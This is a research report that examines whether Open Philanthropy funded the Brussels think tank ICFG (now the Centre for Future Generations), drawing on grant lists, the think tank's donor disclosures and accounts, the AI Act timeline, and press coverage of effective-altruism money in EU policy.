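# Open Philanthropy and the Funding of the International Center for Future Generations

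## The think tank, the funder and the EU's AI law

The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) is a think tank in Brussels that works on EU policy for artificial intelligence and other new technologies. Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker and the largest funder linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Part of that movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. ICFG writes about some of the same risks for the officials who draft and enforce the EU's AI Act, so people who follow that law have reason to ask whether Open Philanthropy has funded ICFG's work and, if so, when and by how much. The relevant public records are the funder's lists of grants, the think tank's disclosures, and press reporting on effective-altruism money in Brussels.

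### ICFG from Rotterdam to Brussels

Steven Schuurman, co-founder of the software company Elastic, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, launched the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) in March 2021. According to ICFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), the organisation hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam in March 2022, then opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023. Two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, provided the seed money. Schuurman chairs the board, which includes the Oxford economist Ian Goldin. Thomas Lingard, who had run sustainability at Unilever, became chief executive in March 2025.

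The think tank took its present name, Centre for Future Generations (CFG), at the end of 2024. Rowan Emslie, its communications chief, announced the change in *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*, and joked that nobody could remember a four-letter initialism. The post is undated, but Emslie wrote it just after the European Parliament confirmed the new College of Commissioners in late November 2024. Two months earlier, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, still used the old name.

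Both names refer to the same two legal bodies, a Dutch foundation and a Belgian non-profit association. The association was set up in May 2023 and employs staff in Brussels with money the foundation donates. An outside grant would therefore most likely go to the foundation, and anyone searching for one has to try the old name, the new name and both spellings of "Centre".

### What ICFG has published on AI

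ICFG's best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", a public research institute modelled loosely on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested the idea in 2024, and ICFG published a first report on it that year. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the second report, followed in January 2025. It is much more specific and estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Programme directors with wide freedom would fund outside teams, as at the American defence research agency ARPA, while in-house teams would handle work that needs close collaboration or tight security. Member countries, initially EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada, would keep ultimate control. ICFG recommended a Joint Undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty as the legal basis, relying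 on an analysis it had commissioned from The Good Lobby.

Much of the case for the institute is economic. The blueprint draws on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and on the gap between European and American companies in adopting AI. It also makes a safety argument, that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable and that a public institute could work on that problem without a company's commercial pressures.

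In the summer of 2025 the same team published *The future of AI*, a Centre for Future Generations paper that sets out five scenarios for the coming years of AI. The scenarios differ in whether using AI to do AI research leads to rapid gains or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced systems or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", models run out of good training data and settle into narrow uses. One ending is a mild "AI winter" with cheap, widely available tools. In the other, hackers strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, which leads to a wave of cybercrime. ICFG intended the scenarios to be used for testing policies, and in April 2026 it published the twenty policy options, out of more than forty, that had performed well in all five.

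ICFG also had documented contact with Open Philanthropy through the scenario project. In its Manifund funding application, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, the team wrote that it had developed the scenarios with input from experts at Open Philanthropy, the RAND Corporation, Epoch AI and other organisations. The application mentions no money from Open Philanthropy.

ICFG's work on enforcement is its work most closely related to the AI Act. Its staff keep a public database of measures that EU and national authorities have taken against the largest technology companies under four laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement initiative* dates the latest update to 15 September 2026. The AI Act has so far accounted for a small share of these measures. The Centre's *Enforcement spotlight*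 (2025) reported 86 actions under the Digital Services Act and 20 under the other three laws together, but that count dates from the spring of 2025, before most of the AI Act applied.

In December 2025, the research institute RAND Europe released the most ambitious of the AI publications, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Negele, Juijn and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources on artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They judged that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe was not ready, noting that it hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and that its AI companies are six to twelve months behind the frontier. Their one formal recommendation is for the Commission President to commission an "AGI Preparedness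 Report" with the political weight of the Draghi report. Four of the eleven authors worked at ICFG, and the others came from RAND and several universities and institutes.

### The move to Arq

In 2026 ICFG gave up most of this work. Its board decided to transfer the advanced AI portfolio to a new foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel, who had joined ICFG in November 2022 and later led its AI programme. The Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* describes Arq as financially and operationally independent. The announcement is undated, but two other documents indicate roughly when the transfer happened. The *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), which the board approved in November 2025, still put a CERN for AI at the centre of the AI programme for 2026. By 11 June 2026, Europe 2031's *About* (2026), a page about a scenario of European decline, listed Daan Juijn as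 Arq's director of research. David Janků, who co-wrote the AGI report with Juijn, has also moved to Arq.

ICFG kept the enforcement database and still lists advanced AI among its programmes, now with a focus on how much AI systems should decide for themselves. Because of the split, a grant for the same people and the same line of research could be listed under ICFG in 2025 and under Arq in 2026. Arq's finances are harder to examine. TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty* states that the foundation does not disclose its funders. This is weak evidence, though, because the article is unsigned and credits the scenario to a co-author whom the scenario's own page does not list.

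### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and Tuna is a former journalist. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them, so the same grant can appear under either name. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so grants may also appear under that name. It funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and its grants on AI risk go to both technical research and policy organisations.

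Effective altruists compare causes by how much good an extra euro or hour of work would do. Some conclude that preventing a disaster from advanced AI, even an unlikely one, ranks near the top because so many present and future lives would be at stake. The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) used similar language in its 2023 governance plan, calling itself "cause-neutral and solution agnostic" and placing its mission in the area of "catastrophic and existential risk". Cause neutrality, a stock term of effective altruism, means choosing a cause only by the good one can do there. The 2025 policy plan keeps the "cause-neutral" wording but replaces the older text's unknown "existential risks" with "risks of emerging technologies". The vocabulary ICFG shares with effective altruism may explain why people suspect a funding link, but it does not establish one, and plenty of people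 who worry about future generations have no tie to the movement.

### The AI Act's calendar

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month after ICFG's launch. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and both institutions adopted the text in 2024. The law entered into force that August but applies in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed on 2 August 2025. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection commissioner (IDPC), the Commission can enforce those rules against new models from August 2026 and against older ones from August 2027.

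| Date | ICFG | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Launch | |
| April 2021 | | Commission proposal |
| March 2022 | First staff, Rotterdam office | |
| September 2023 | Brussels headquarters | Final negotiations under way |
| December 2023 | | Political agreement |
| August 2024 | | Entry into force |
| January 2025 | CERN for AI blueprint | |
| February 2025 | | First bans apply |
| Summer 2025 | Five AI scenarios | General-purpose AI rules apply |
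| December 2025 | AGI report with RAND Europe | |
| 2026 | AI portfolio moves to Arq | Negotiators agree on amendments |

The later stages have been delayed. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) still expected in September 2025 that the EU would complete implementation by 2027. Two months later the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. HumanXAI's *Daily Brief* (2026) reported on 1 May that twelve hours of talks on the amendments had ended without agreement. A deal came afterwards, according to a headline in the AI Bulletin from CDT Europe, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology. If the deal follows the Commission's proposal, the last stage will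 move to 2028.

ICFG thus reached Brussels about three months before the political agreement, after the Commission, the Parliament and the member states had all settled their opening positions. Some earlier contact is possible, since Reddel was already working on AI in Rotterdam. But ICFG's major AI publications date from 2024 or later, and they concern what came after the agreement: enforcement, public investment, and preparation for systems more capable than those that existed when the Act was drafted. A grant to ICFG in 2024 or 2025, if one exists, could have paid for work on how the EU applies or amends the Act, but it would have come too late to influence the agreement of December 2023.

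ICFG also answers EU consultations. In one submission, on the EU's plan for AI in science, the Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues for concentrating resources on foundational advances. This position on research spending is close to the CERN for AI proposal, but it doesn't show what ICFG wanted from the Act's provisions.

### Three routes for the money

A funder's money can reach a think tank through a direct grant, a regrant or a donor-advised fund, and each route leaves different records.

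In a direct grant, the foundation awards the €100,000 to the think tank by name. The grant appears in both the foundation's grant list and the think tank's accounts, and either document is enough to show who gave the money and who received it.

In a regrant, the foundation might give €1 million to an intermediary for work on AI policy, and the intermediary's staff might decide to pass €100,000 of it to the think tank. The foundation's list would show €1 million to the intermediary, while the think tank's accounts would show €100,000 from the intermediary. Neither document would name both the foundation and the think tank, even though nobody had concealed anything. People can reasonably disagree about whether the foundation "funded" the think tank, since the foundation's staff did not choose the think tank and may not have known about the payment.

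A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The foundation, or one of the people behind it, pays €100,000 into the account and recommends a gift to the think tank. The charity then makes the gift in its own name. The donor picked the recipient in this case, but the think tank may list only the charity, or an anonymous donor if the donor asked for that.

An empty result in a funder's grant database is therefore strong evidence against a direct grant, provided the database is complete, but much weaker evidence against the other two. ICFG has already received money whose original source is hard to trace. Through the application that mentions Open Philanthropy's experts, it received $30,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The Manifund grant page lists the programme as the giver, but not the people who provided the money.

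## What the funder's grant records show

The published grant list of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, has no entry for ICFG between the think tank's launch in March 2021 and April 2024. The records since then are patchy, but they also show no grant to ICFG or to Arq, which took over its AI programme in 2026. The list up to April 2024 is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy made no direct grant to ICFG before negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The later records are weak evidence that it made none after April 2024, the period in which ICFG published nearly all of its major work on AI.

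### The list up to April 2024

An archived copy of Good Ventures' grant list, dated 17 May 2024, has hundreds of entries for those three years, each with a title, recipient, month, amount and usually a focus area. A typical entry lists $1,461,194 in general support for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, in April 2024, under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". No entry names the International Center for Future Generations or the Centre for Future Generations, with either spelling of "Center". The list therefore also has no entry for Stichting Centre for Future Generations, the name that the think tank's Dutch foundation uses on Manifund.

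The list includes grants as small as $3,000, for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, so a grant would not have been left out for being small. The funder also supported Dutch recipients. EA Netherlands received $25,000 for an AI safety retreat in April 2024, and the giving platform Doneer Effectief received $836,000 in August 2023. Good Ventures also published grants for work aimed at the EU institutions, such as $225,000 to the Pandemic Action Network in February 2024 for advocacy on aid at the European Commission.

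Some entries list no recipient organisation. The largest, from April 2022, is $15,228,352 for deep learning projects in AI alignment, which is technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. ICFG would have been an unlikely recipient because it does policy work and had hired its first staff a month earlier. Most of the other entries without a named recipient are for scholarships, fellowships and prizes.

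The list may contain duplicates. A grant of $1,008,127 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for the same 2022 training programme, appears in both April and June of that year. The Arc Institute's $24 million also appears twice, three months apart. Duplicates would inflate any total of the funder's spending but have little bearing on whether ICFG received any of it.

More troubling, at least one grant is missing from the Good Ventures list. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research and Advocacy (January 2022)* describes $697,268 that Open Philanthropy recommended for research and advocacy on European development aid. Another donor most likely paid. Still, a search of the Good Ventures list alone would have missed this grant, which was for European policy work, as a grant to ICFG would have been.

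### What the funder leaves out

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a database with the "vast majority" of the grants it has made. In rare cases, the funder leaves a grant out because publishing it could endanger the grantee's safety or privacy or make its work much less effective. It says this is most likely in sensitive political or legal environments.

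Open Philanthropy could have made a secret grant to ICFG, but that would have been an exception to how it treated similar organisations. It published its grants to several other policy groups in Europe, even though the same argument for secrecy would apply to them: officials might take a group's advice less seriously if they associated it with an American billionaire.

Delay is a more ordinary problem. Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry within a few months of the award and sometimes waits for the grantee's own announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, an earlier account, describes the steps before publication. The communications team drafted a description, the staff member who had investigated the grant approved it, and the grantee sometimes reviewed it. Backlogs delayed some pages. The Good Ventures list of May 2024 may therefore lack some awards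 from the preceding winter and spring, but awards made before autumn 2023 had more than half a year to appear.

Open Philanthropy has also explained its grants less over the years. It stopped writing in detail about every grant and began to use the word "transparency" less, because the word had "too strong a connotation of comprehensiveness". It still published a page with a short summary for most grants until mid-2025. For a newer grant, an outsider may find little more than a database entry. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking money for AI safety work, bases its figures for Coefficient Giving on the public grants of two funds, and its author does not know the total of the non-public ones.

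None of these databases would reliably reveal a regrant. Between February 2022 and December 2023, Good Ventures made four regranting awards, totalling about $19.3 million, to Effective Altruism Funds, which passes money on to smaller projects. Two of the four also covered operating costs, and none of the entries lists the final recipients. Some grant descriptions do identify a beneficiary other than the formal recipient. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to support research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. No comparable description in these records mentions ICFG, but this is weak evidence that it received no regrant, because the entries for the large regranting awards don't list final recipients.

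### Grants since April 2024

The Good Ventures list ends more than two and a half years before this report. ICFG released its main AI publications during that gap, so if Open Philanthropy ever became interested in funding the think tank, it probably did so then.

The evidence for these years is a small sample. A page of Open Philanthropy's grants database, archived in November 2025, lists 25 grants, none to ICFG. Those under the AI heading include $1,610,178 for the American group SeedAI and $500,000 for a leadership programme at Speculative Technologies. The dates are missing from the archived page, so it is unclear which months it covers. According to Longterm Wiki, the funder has made more than 2,600 grants. The page shows only about 1% of them, so a grant to ICFG could easily be among the rest.

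The November 2025 page has no information about Arq because the foundation did not yet exist. Web searches turn up no grant to Arq from Coefficient Giving. When the Centre for Future Generations announced the split, it did not say who would fund Arq.

Coefficient Giving was looking for organisations of this kind. Its open call for AI governance proposals closed on 25 January 2026. The funder wrote, in a notice reproduced by the grant-search site Granted AI, that it had already financed some of the applications and expected its giving in the field to grow during 2026. It also planned to spend less staff time on that call and more on finding gaps to fill itself. An award to ICFG or Arq could have come from either approach, and given the usual delay it might not be public yet. The obvious place to look for one is the complete databases of the two funds that the bulletin draws on, Navigating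 Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities.

### Grants to other European policy organisations

Open Philanthropy has funded several European organisations that do work similar to ICFG's. The table shows the main awards. Open Philanthropy itself announced the award to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks. The other awards come from the Good Ventures list.

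| Recipient | Base | Purpose | Amount | Month of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford | AI field building | $2,537,600 | November 2021 |
| Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now interface) | Berlin | AI policy analysis | $444,000 | March 2022 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford | General support | $1,500,000 | May 2023 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | General support | $1,461,194 | April 2024 |
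| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | General support | £4,000,000 over three years | Not given |

With the London grant, Open Philanthropy made an unusual promise to match whatever the centre raised elsewhere, pound for pound, up to another £3 million. The total could therefore reach £7 million, or about $9.1 million at the exchange rates the funder used. The award is not on the Good Ventures list, so either it came after April 2024 or a different donor paid.

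Of these organisations, interface has the closest connection to the AI Act. It is a German technology policy think tank that works on EU and national law, and it received its grant while the Parliament and the member states were still working out their positions on the Act. It lists Coefficient Giving among its five largest funders of 2024, which suggests that the support continued or resumed. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies regulation in several jurisdictions, including the EU. The Simon Institute concentrates on the United Nations, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience mostly advises the British government.

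The Good Ventures list includes no AI policy organisation headquartered in Brussels. The funder did support groups based there for other causes. Eurogroup for Animals received $405,466 for fish welfare in October 2023, and the European Institute for Animal Law and Policy received $430,000 a year earlier. Judging by the list, Open Philanthropy was more visible in Brussels as a funder of animal advocates than of AI policy while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The list may understate its AI policy funding in Brussels, because regrants and fellowships need not appear under the name of a Brussels organisation.

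The comparison makes a grant to ICFG more plausible, because the funder evidently funds European think tanks that work on AI. It also makes the absence of a recorded grant to ICFG up to April 2024 stronger evidence that there was none in that period, because the funder published such grants under the recipients' names. Even the smallest award in the table is almost fifteen times the $30,000 that ICFG received from ACX Grants, and a payment of that size should be hard to miss in a small think tank's accounts.

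### RAND as a possible intermediary

RAND, an American research institute, has received far more from Open Philanthropy than any organisation in the table. In 2023 alone, Good Ventures listed three grants to RAND totalling $30 million: $5.5 million in April for fellowships and research on emerging technology, $14 million in May for biosecurity policy, and $10.5 million in October for "Emerging Technology Initiatives", listed under AI risk. RAND's European arm, RAND Europe, published the AGI report with ICFG in December 2025, but this does not show that any of the grant money reached ICFG.

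For Open Philanthropy's money to have reached ICFG through RAND, some of the 2023 money, or a later grant, would have had to be available for a European project two years on. RAND would have had to assign it to RAND Europe for this report, and RAND Europe would have had to pay ICFG, most likely through a subcontract. The shared byline is not evidence for any of these steps, because researchers from different institutions often write together while each draws a salary from their own employer. If co-authorship with RAND were enough to show a payment, the universities and institutes of the report's other authors would also count as recipients of Open Philanthropy's money.

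It is also possible that ICFG paid RAND Europe for research or editing, or that neither paid the other. Even without being paid, ICFG could have benefited from a grant to RAND. If Open Philanthropy's money covered the time of RAND's researchers, ICFG would have had their help with a report it wanted to publish, and RAND's name on the cover. Some people would call that indirect support, but it is not funding of ICFG that a grant list or a set of accounts could confirm. Evidence of a payment to ICFG would have to come from a subcontract, a funding statement in the report that mentions such a payment, or an entry for RAND among ICFG's sources of income.

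## What the think tank discloses about its donors

ICFG's written list of donors does not include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or RAND. It includes three donors with ties to effective altruism: the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Giving What We Can USA and ACX Grants. It also includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for clients ICFG does not name. ICFG discloses the amount for only two of its ten listed donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its budget comes from people linked to effective altruism.

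The written list comes from a 2025 version of the Centre for Future Generations' *Funding principles* page. The 2026 version of the page and the centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show programme donors as logos, which could include a newer donor missing from the written list.

### The founding donors

The seed money from the Dreamery and Tanka foundations covers ICFG's baseline costs for its first five years. ICFG's 2023 governance plan put Dreamery's contribution at €2 million a year, or €10 million in all. Dreamery is part of Steven Schuurman's philanthropy and has also backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at the European level. It has no evident link to effective altruism.

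A third foundation, Powoki, gives general operating support. ICFG does not explain who is behind Tanka or Powoki, and web searches turn up no owner for either. The missing information matters more for general support than for programme grants, because ICFG can spend general support on any of its work, including AI. Still, Open Philanthropy usually gave to such think tanks under its own name.

### The programme donors

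The other seven donors support particular programmes, but the written list does not match donors to programmes. Matches marked "probably" or "possibly" in the table are inferences from the donor's field.

| Donor | Programme | Link to effective altruism | Original source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed client or clients |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Probably AI | Yes | Several unnamed donors |
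| LAD Climate Fund, through DAFgiving360 | Probably climate interventions | None evident | Fund led by three former technology entrepreneurs |
| Long Term for Planet and People | Possibly climate interventions | None evident | Unnamed donors to the charity |
| ARIA | Climate interventions | None evident | British government |
| Giving What We Can USA | Possibly climate interventions | Yes | Unnamed donors |
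| ACX Grants, with Manifund | AI scenarios | Yes | Unnamed donors |

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, has a clear connection to effective altruism. Its manager, JueYan Zhang, spent a decade "earning-to-give", according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang*. This practice, which effective altruists popularised, means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants since September 2023, but it does not name the donors. A draft profile from Manifold Markets (2025), marked as very out of date, describes them as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. Moskovitz and Tuna give far more than that, but an old draft is not enough to rule them out.

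Of the donors on the list, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is the most likely to have passed on money from Open Philanthropy. It is a public charity in California that manages donor-advised funds for many wealthy people and companies. Open Philanthropy has made some of its own grants through a fund there, and researchers thanking Open Philanthropy have often named both organizations. But the foundation has so many other clients that its listing is only weak evidence of a connection. ICFG also named the LAD Climate Fund as the source of a gift from DAFgiving360, another manager of donor-advised funds, and could have named Open Philanthropy in the same way if it had been the source of the Silicon Valley money. That money more likely came from a private donor who wanted to stay anonymous.

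ACX Grants is the smallest donor whose contribution is known, and the best documented. Its $30,000 grant, less than half a per cent of ICFG's income in 2025, arrived as €25,613 after currency conversion and transfer fees. ICFG said in a final report posted on Manifund in July 2026 that it had spent €25,034.62 on part of a foresight analyst's salary from January to April. The rest went on software, travel and a working lunch, and ICFG covered an overspend of €18.39 itself. The programme's founder, Scott Alexander, has written about effective altruism for years and has many readers in the movement.

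### Money for climate work

Several of the programme donors appear to be paying for ICFG's work on solar radiation modification, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the SAFEGEOGOV project, which ICFG began in June 2025 with the University of Leeds and the OECD. The partners are writing scenarios for how governments might regulate the technology in the 2030s. The LAD Climate Fund promotes research on the same technology and its governance. Andrew Verhalen, Larry Birenbaum and David Schwartz lead the fund, according to the *Governance and Funding* page of SRM360, which the fund also supports.

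Long Term for Planet and People is a British charity concerned with sustainable development. Its chair, Cressida Pollock, is also secretary of ICFG's board. Open Charities' *Ltpp* puts the charity's spending at £3.5 million in 2024. In LTPP (2023), the charity compares its size with that of much larger climate and conservation funders. Like Dreamery, it is on ICFG's donor list and has close ties to a member of ICFG's board.

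The entry for Giving What We Can USA may also record a climate grant. Giving What We Can is an effective-altruist organisation that asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In October 2025 the climate charity evaluator Giving Green announced that its fund planned to support ICFG's Climate Interventions programme. Giving Green's *Centre for Future Generations* (2025) describes the grant as general support for the programme and says ICFG planned to spend it on staff, events, paid partnerships and a 2026 conference in Brussels. ICFG's written list does not include Giving Green, possibly because Giving What We Can USA handled the payment.

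That match is unconfirmed. Giving Green's announcement describes a planned grant, gives no amount and does not mention Giving What We Can. The entry could instead represent gifts from other donors who use Giving What We Can. If it is the Giving Green grant, one of the three donors with ties to effective altruism was funding climate policy, not AI.

Open Philanthropy has also funded solar geoengineering research, so anyone who searches only its AI grants could miss a payment to ICFG. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) traces funding in this field from January 2020 to September 2025. Of the 24 philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy was one of only two that published their contributions. It gave the Degrees Initiative, a British organisation, $5 million in 2021 and $2 million in 2024. The study's chart of payments whose size is known includes ICFG, as well as Leeds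 and the OECD, ICFG's partners in SAFEGEOGOV. ARIA is therefore the most likely source of ICFG's payment. The money is unlikely to have come through the Degrees Initiative, because ICFG is based in Brussels and the Degrees Initiative gives its research money to scientists in poorer countries.

### Income and reserves

ICFG's Dutch foundation files an ANBI form, the yearly disclosure that the Netherlands requires of tax-exempt charities. Two of these forms, Centre for Future Generations' *Standaardformulier publicatieplicht Fondswervende instellingen* (2025) and *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)* (2025), cover 2023 to 2025. The table's last column assumes that Dreamery paid its €2 million each year as planned.

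| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Reserve at year end | Dreamery's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,660,000 | €1,962,502 | +€697,498 | €3,882,513 | 75% |
| 2024 | €3,730,060 | €4,796,626 | −€1,066,566 | €2,815,947 | 54% |
| 2025 | €5,416,507 | €7,121,698 | −€1,705,191 | €464,976 | 37% |

On that assumption, income from everyone except Dreamery rose from €0.66 million in 2023 to €3.42 million in 2025. The forms list all of it on one line, as grants from other non-profit organisations, without naming donors. A grant of €500,000 would have been about 9% of total income in 2025, and these accounts would not show it separately.

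The 2023 figure is more informative because it is a round number, exactly €2,660,000. That suggests a few donors, probably the founding ones, gave round amounts in euros. A grant in dollars usually converts to an uneven sum in euros, as the ACX money did, so the round total is modest additional evidence against an American grant in the year when negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

The later forms are harder to interpret. ICFG's short-term liabilities rose from €39,938 at the end of 2023 to €2.35 million at the end of 2024. Some of that may have been grants that donors paid in advance, in which case money received in 2024 would count as income in 2025. The year a form lists income is therefore only a rough guide to when a donor paid.

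The annual report lists 2025 spending of €7.28 million and income of €5.58 million, each about €160,000 more than on the ANBI form. The form covers only the Dutch foundation, so the Belgian association may have raised and spent the extra amount itself. The foundation recorded €4.77 million of its 2025 spending as "gifts", most of which probably went to the association. The €1.70 million shortfall in the annual report, about 23% of spending, came from reserves. ICFG says it planned to use them to grow before it had confirmed new income.

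The reserve fell by about €646,000 more than the deficit, and the form includes no explanation. The reserve left at the end of 2025 would have covered a little over three weeks of spending at that year's rate. ICFG could not run another deficit of that size in 2026, so it needed to cut costs or find new donors. Moving the AI programme to Arq presumably lowered its costs, though that may not have been the reason for the move. The need for money also makes 2026 a likely year for ICFG to have approached large funders such as Open Philanthropy. Its ANBI form for 2026 is not due until mid-2027.

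The EU Transparency Register may have more detail. Centre for Future Generations' *Financial information* gives ICFG's registration number as 286697151251-49, but web searches do not turn up the entry itself. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* explains that non-commercial organisations must declare their whole budget in the register, not only what they spend on lobbying. The register's rules also require them to name any contributor who provides more than a tenth of the budget. The entry should therefore name the giver of a €600,000 grant in 2025, but it need not name the giver of a €300,000 grant.

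### ICFG's rules on accepting money

ICFG relaxed its funding rules as it looked for more donors. The 2023 governance plan ruled out all corporate donations and government grants. In November 2025, the board of the Centre for Future Generations approved a policy plan that excludes only "primary funding" from governments or corporations and does not define "primary". ARIA's money comes from the British government and would have been hard to accept under the older rule.

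ICFG also refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to further party interests. The rule does not exclude donors who also give to parties, as Dreamery has. None of the rules would prevent ICFG from accepting a grant from Open Philanthropy. ICFG would like no single donor to provide most of its annual income, but expects this to take time.

The policy plan also commits ICFG to listing its funders on its website and in its annual report, but not to publishing amounts, dates or the people behind an intermediary. The written list covers current supporters, so a donor whose only grant was in 2022 could be missing from it.

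### Open Philanthropy and other effective-altruist donors

These disclosures offer little support for the claim that Open Philanthropy funds ICFG. ICFG named a donor as small as ACX Grants, so it seems unlikely to have left out one of the best-known funders in its field, especially one whose help with its scenarios it had openly acknowledged. Any hidden payment would have to have come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of the pooled funds or a foundation whose owner is unknown, and there is no evidence for any of these. The disclosures are weakest for 2026 because ICFG has not yet published accounts for that year.

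Donors linked to effective altruism do pay for some of ICFG's work. ACX Grants paid for AI scenarios, and ICFG lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which exists to reduce risks from AI, among its donors. Nobody has published the amounts needed to show that ICFG is mainly a product of effective-altruist money. If Dreamery paid its €2 million in 2025, all the other donors together provided at most 63% of ICFG's income, and that share includes whatever came from Tanka, Powoki and the climate funders with no evident link to the movement.

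## Press reporting on effective-altruism money in EU AI policy

Journalists have written about effective-altruist lobbying in Brussels, Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, and American money in European think tanks. No known press report describes a grant from Open Philanthropy to ICFG.

Politico covers both Brussels lobbying and Open Philanthropy, so it is a likely place for such a report. Web and news searches for ICFG's old and new names, and for its co-founder Steven Schuurman, found no Politico article about the think tank. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches returned no pages from Politico's own site. The closest result was ICFG's announcement that it had hired Marietje Schaake, a politician and digital rights advocate, which mentioned that Politico had repeatedly ranked her among the most influential Europeans.

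### Politico on Brussels and Washington

The earliest of these reports is about the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against threats to human survival, including advanced AI. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, summarized it and credited the original to Politico. The summary has no byline or date, but it mentions mass layoffs by Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, so it dates from late 2022.

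FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and had three people working there. Its backers included Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. Politico reported that the group had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the draft law, sometimes against the wishes of Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a conservative member of the European Parliament, found FLI's staff pragmatic and technically competent, though sometimes too worried. The summary mentions FLI's ties to effective altruism but does not mention ICFG or Open Philanthropy.

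The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received more money from Buterin than from Musk. On its website, FLI describes Buterin as its largest donor by far.

In October 2023, Politico investigated Open Philanthropy itself in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It traced money from Open Philanthropy to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Some worked for senators drafting AI legislation, and others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Politico also listed large grants to American think tanks, including $97 million over several years to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

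All the offices, agencies and think tanks in that account are American. The fellowships also depend on an American law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. RAND is among the grantees, but Politico wrote about its work on American policy. The investigation therefore can't show that Open Philanthropy had a similar network in Brussels, though it is another example of the funder's use of intermediaries.

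### American money and the AI Office

The Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money looked at a much wider group of donors in an investigation by Salsabil Fayed, Alistair Keepe and Ada Homolova, published on 23 October 2025. In a podcast about the investigation, *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking*, the outlet said a third of the funding for Brussels' most influential think tanks was American. That share is based on figures for 2023, when at least €115 million of about €350 million came from American sources.

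The investigation measured the share of funding that came from Americans, which was €115 million of €350 million, or slightly less than a third. The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for more open lobbying and has done legal work for ICFG, misread this total when it wrote that Americans fund over a third of Brussels' think tanks. The organisations with the most American funding include the World Resources Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, all based in Washington.

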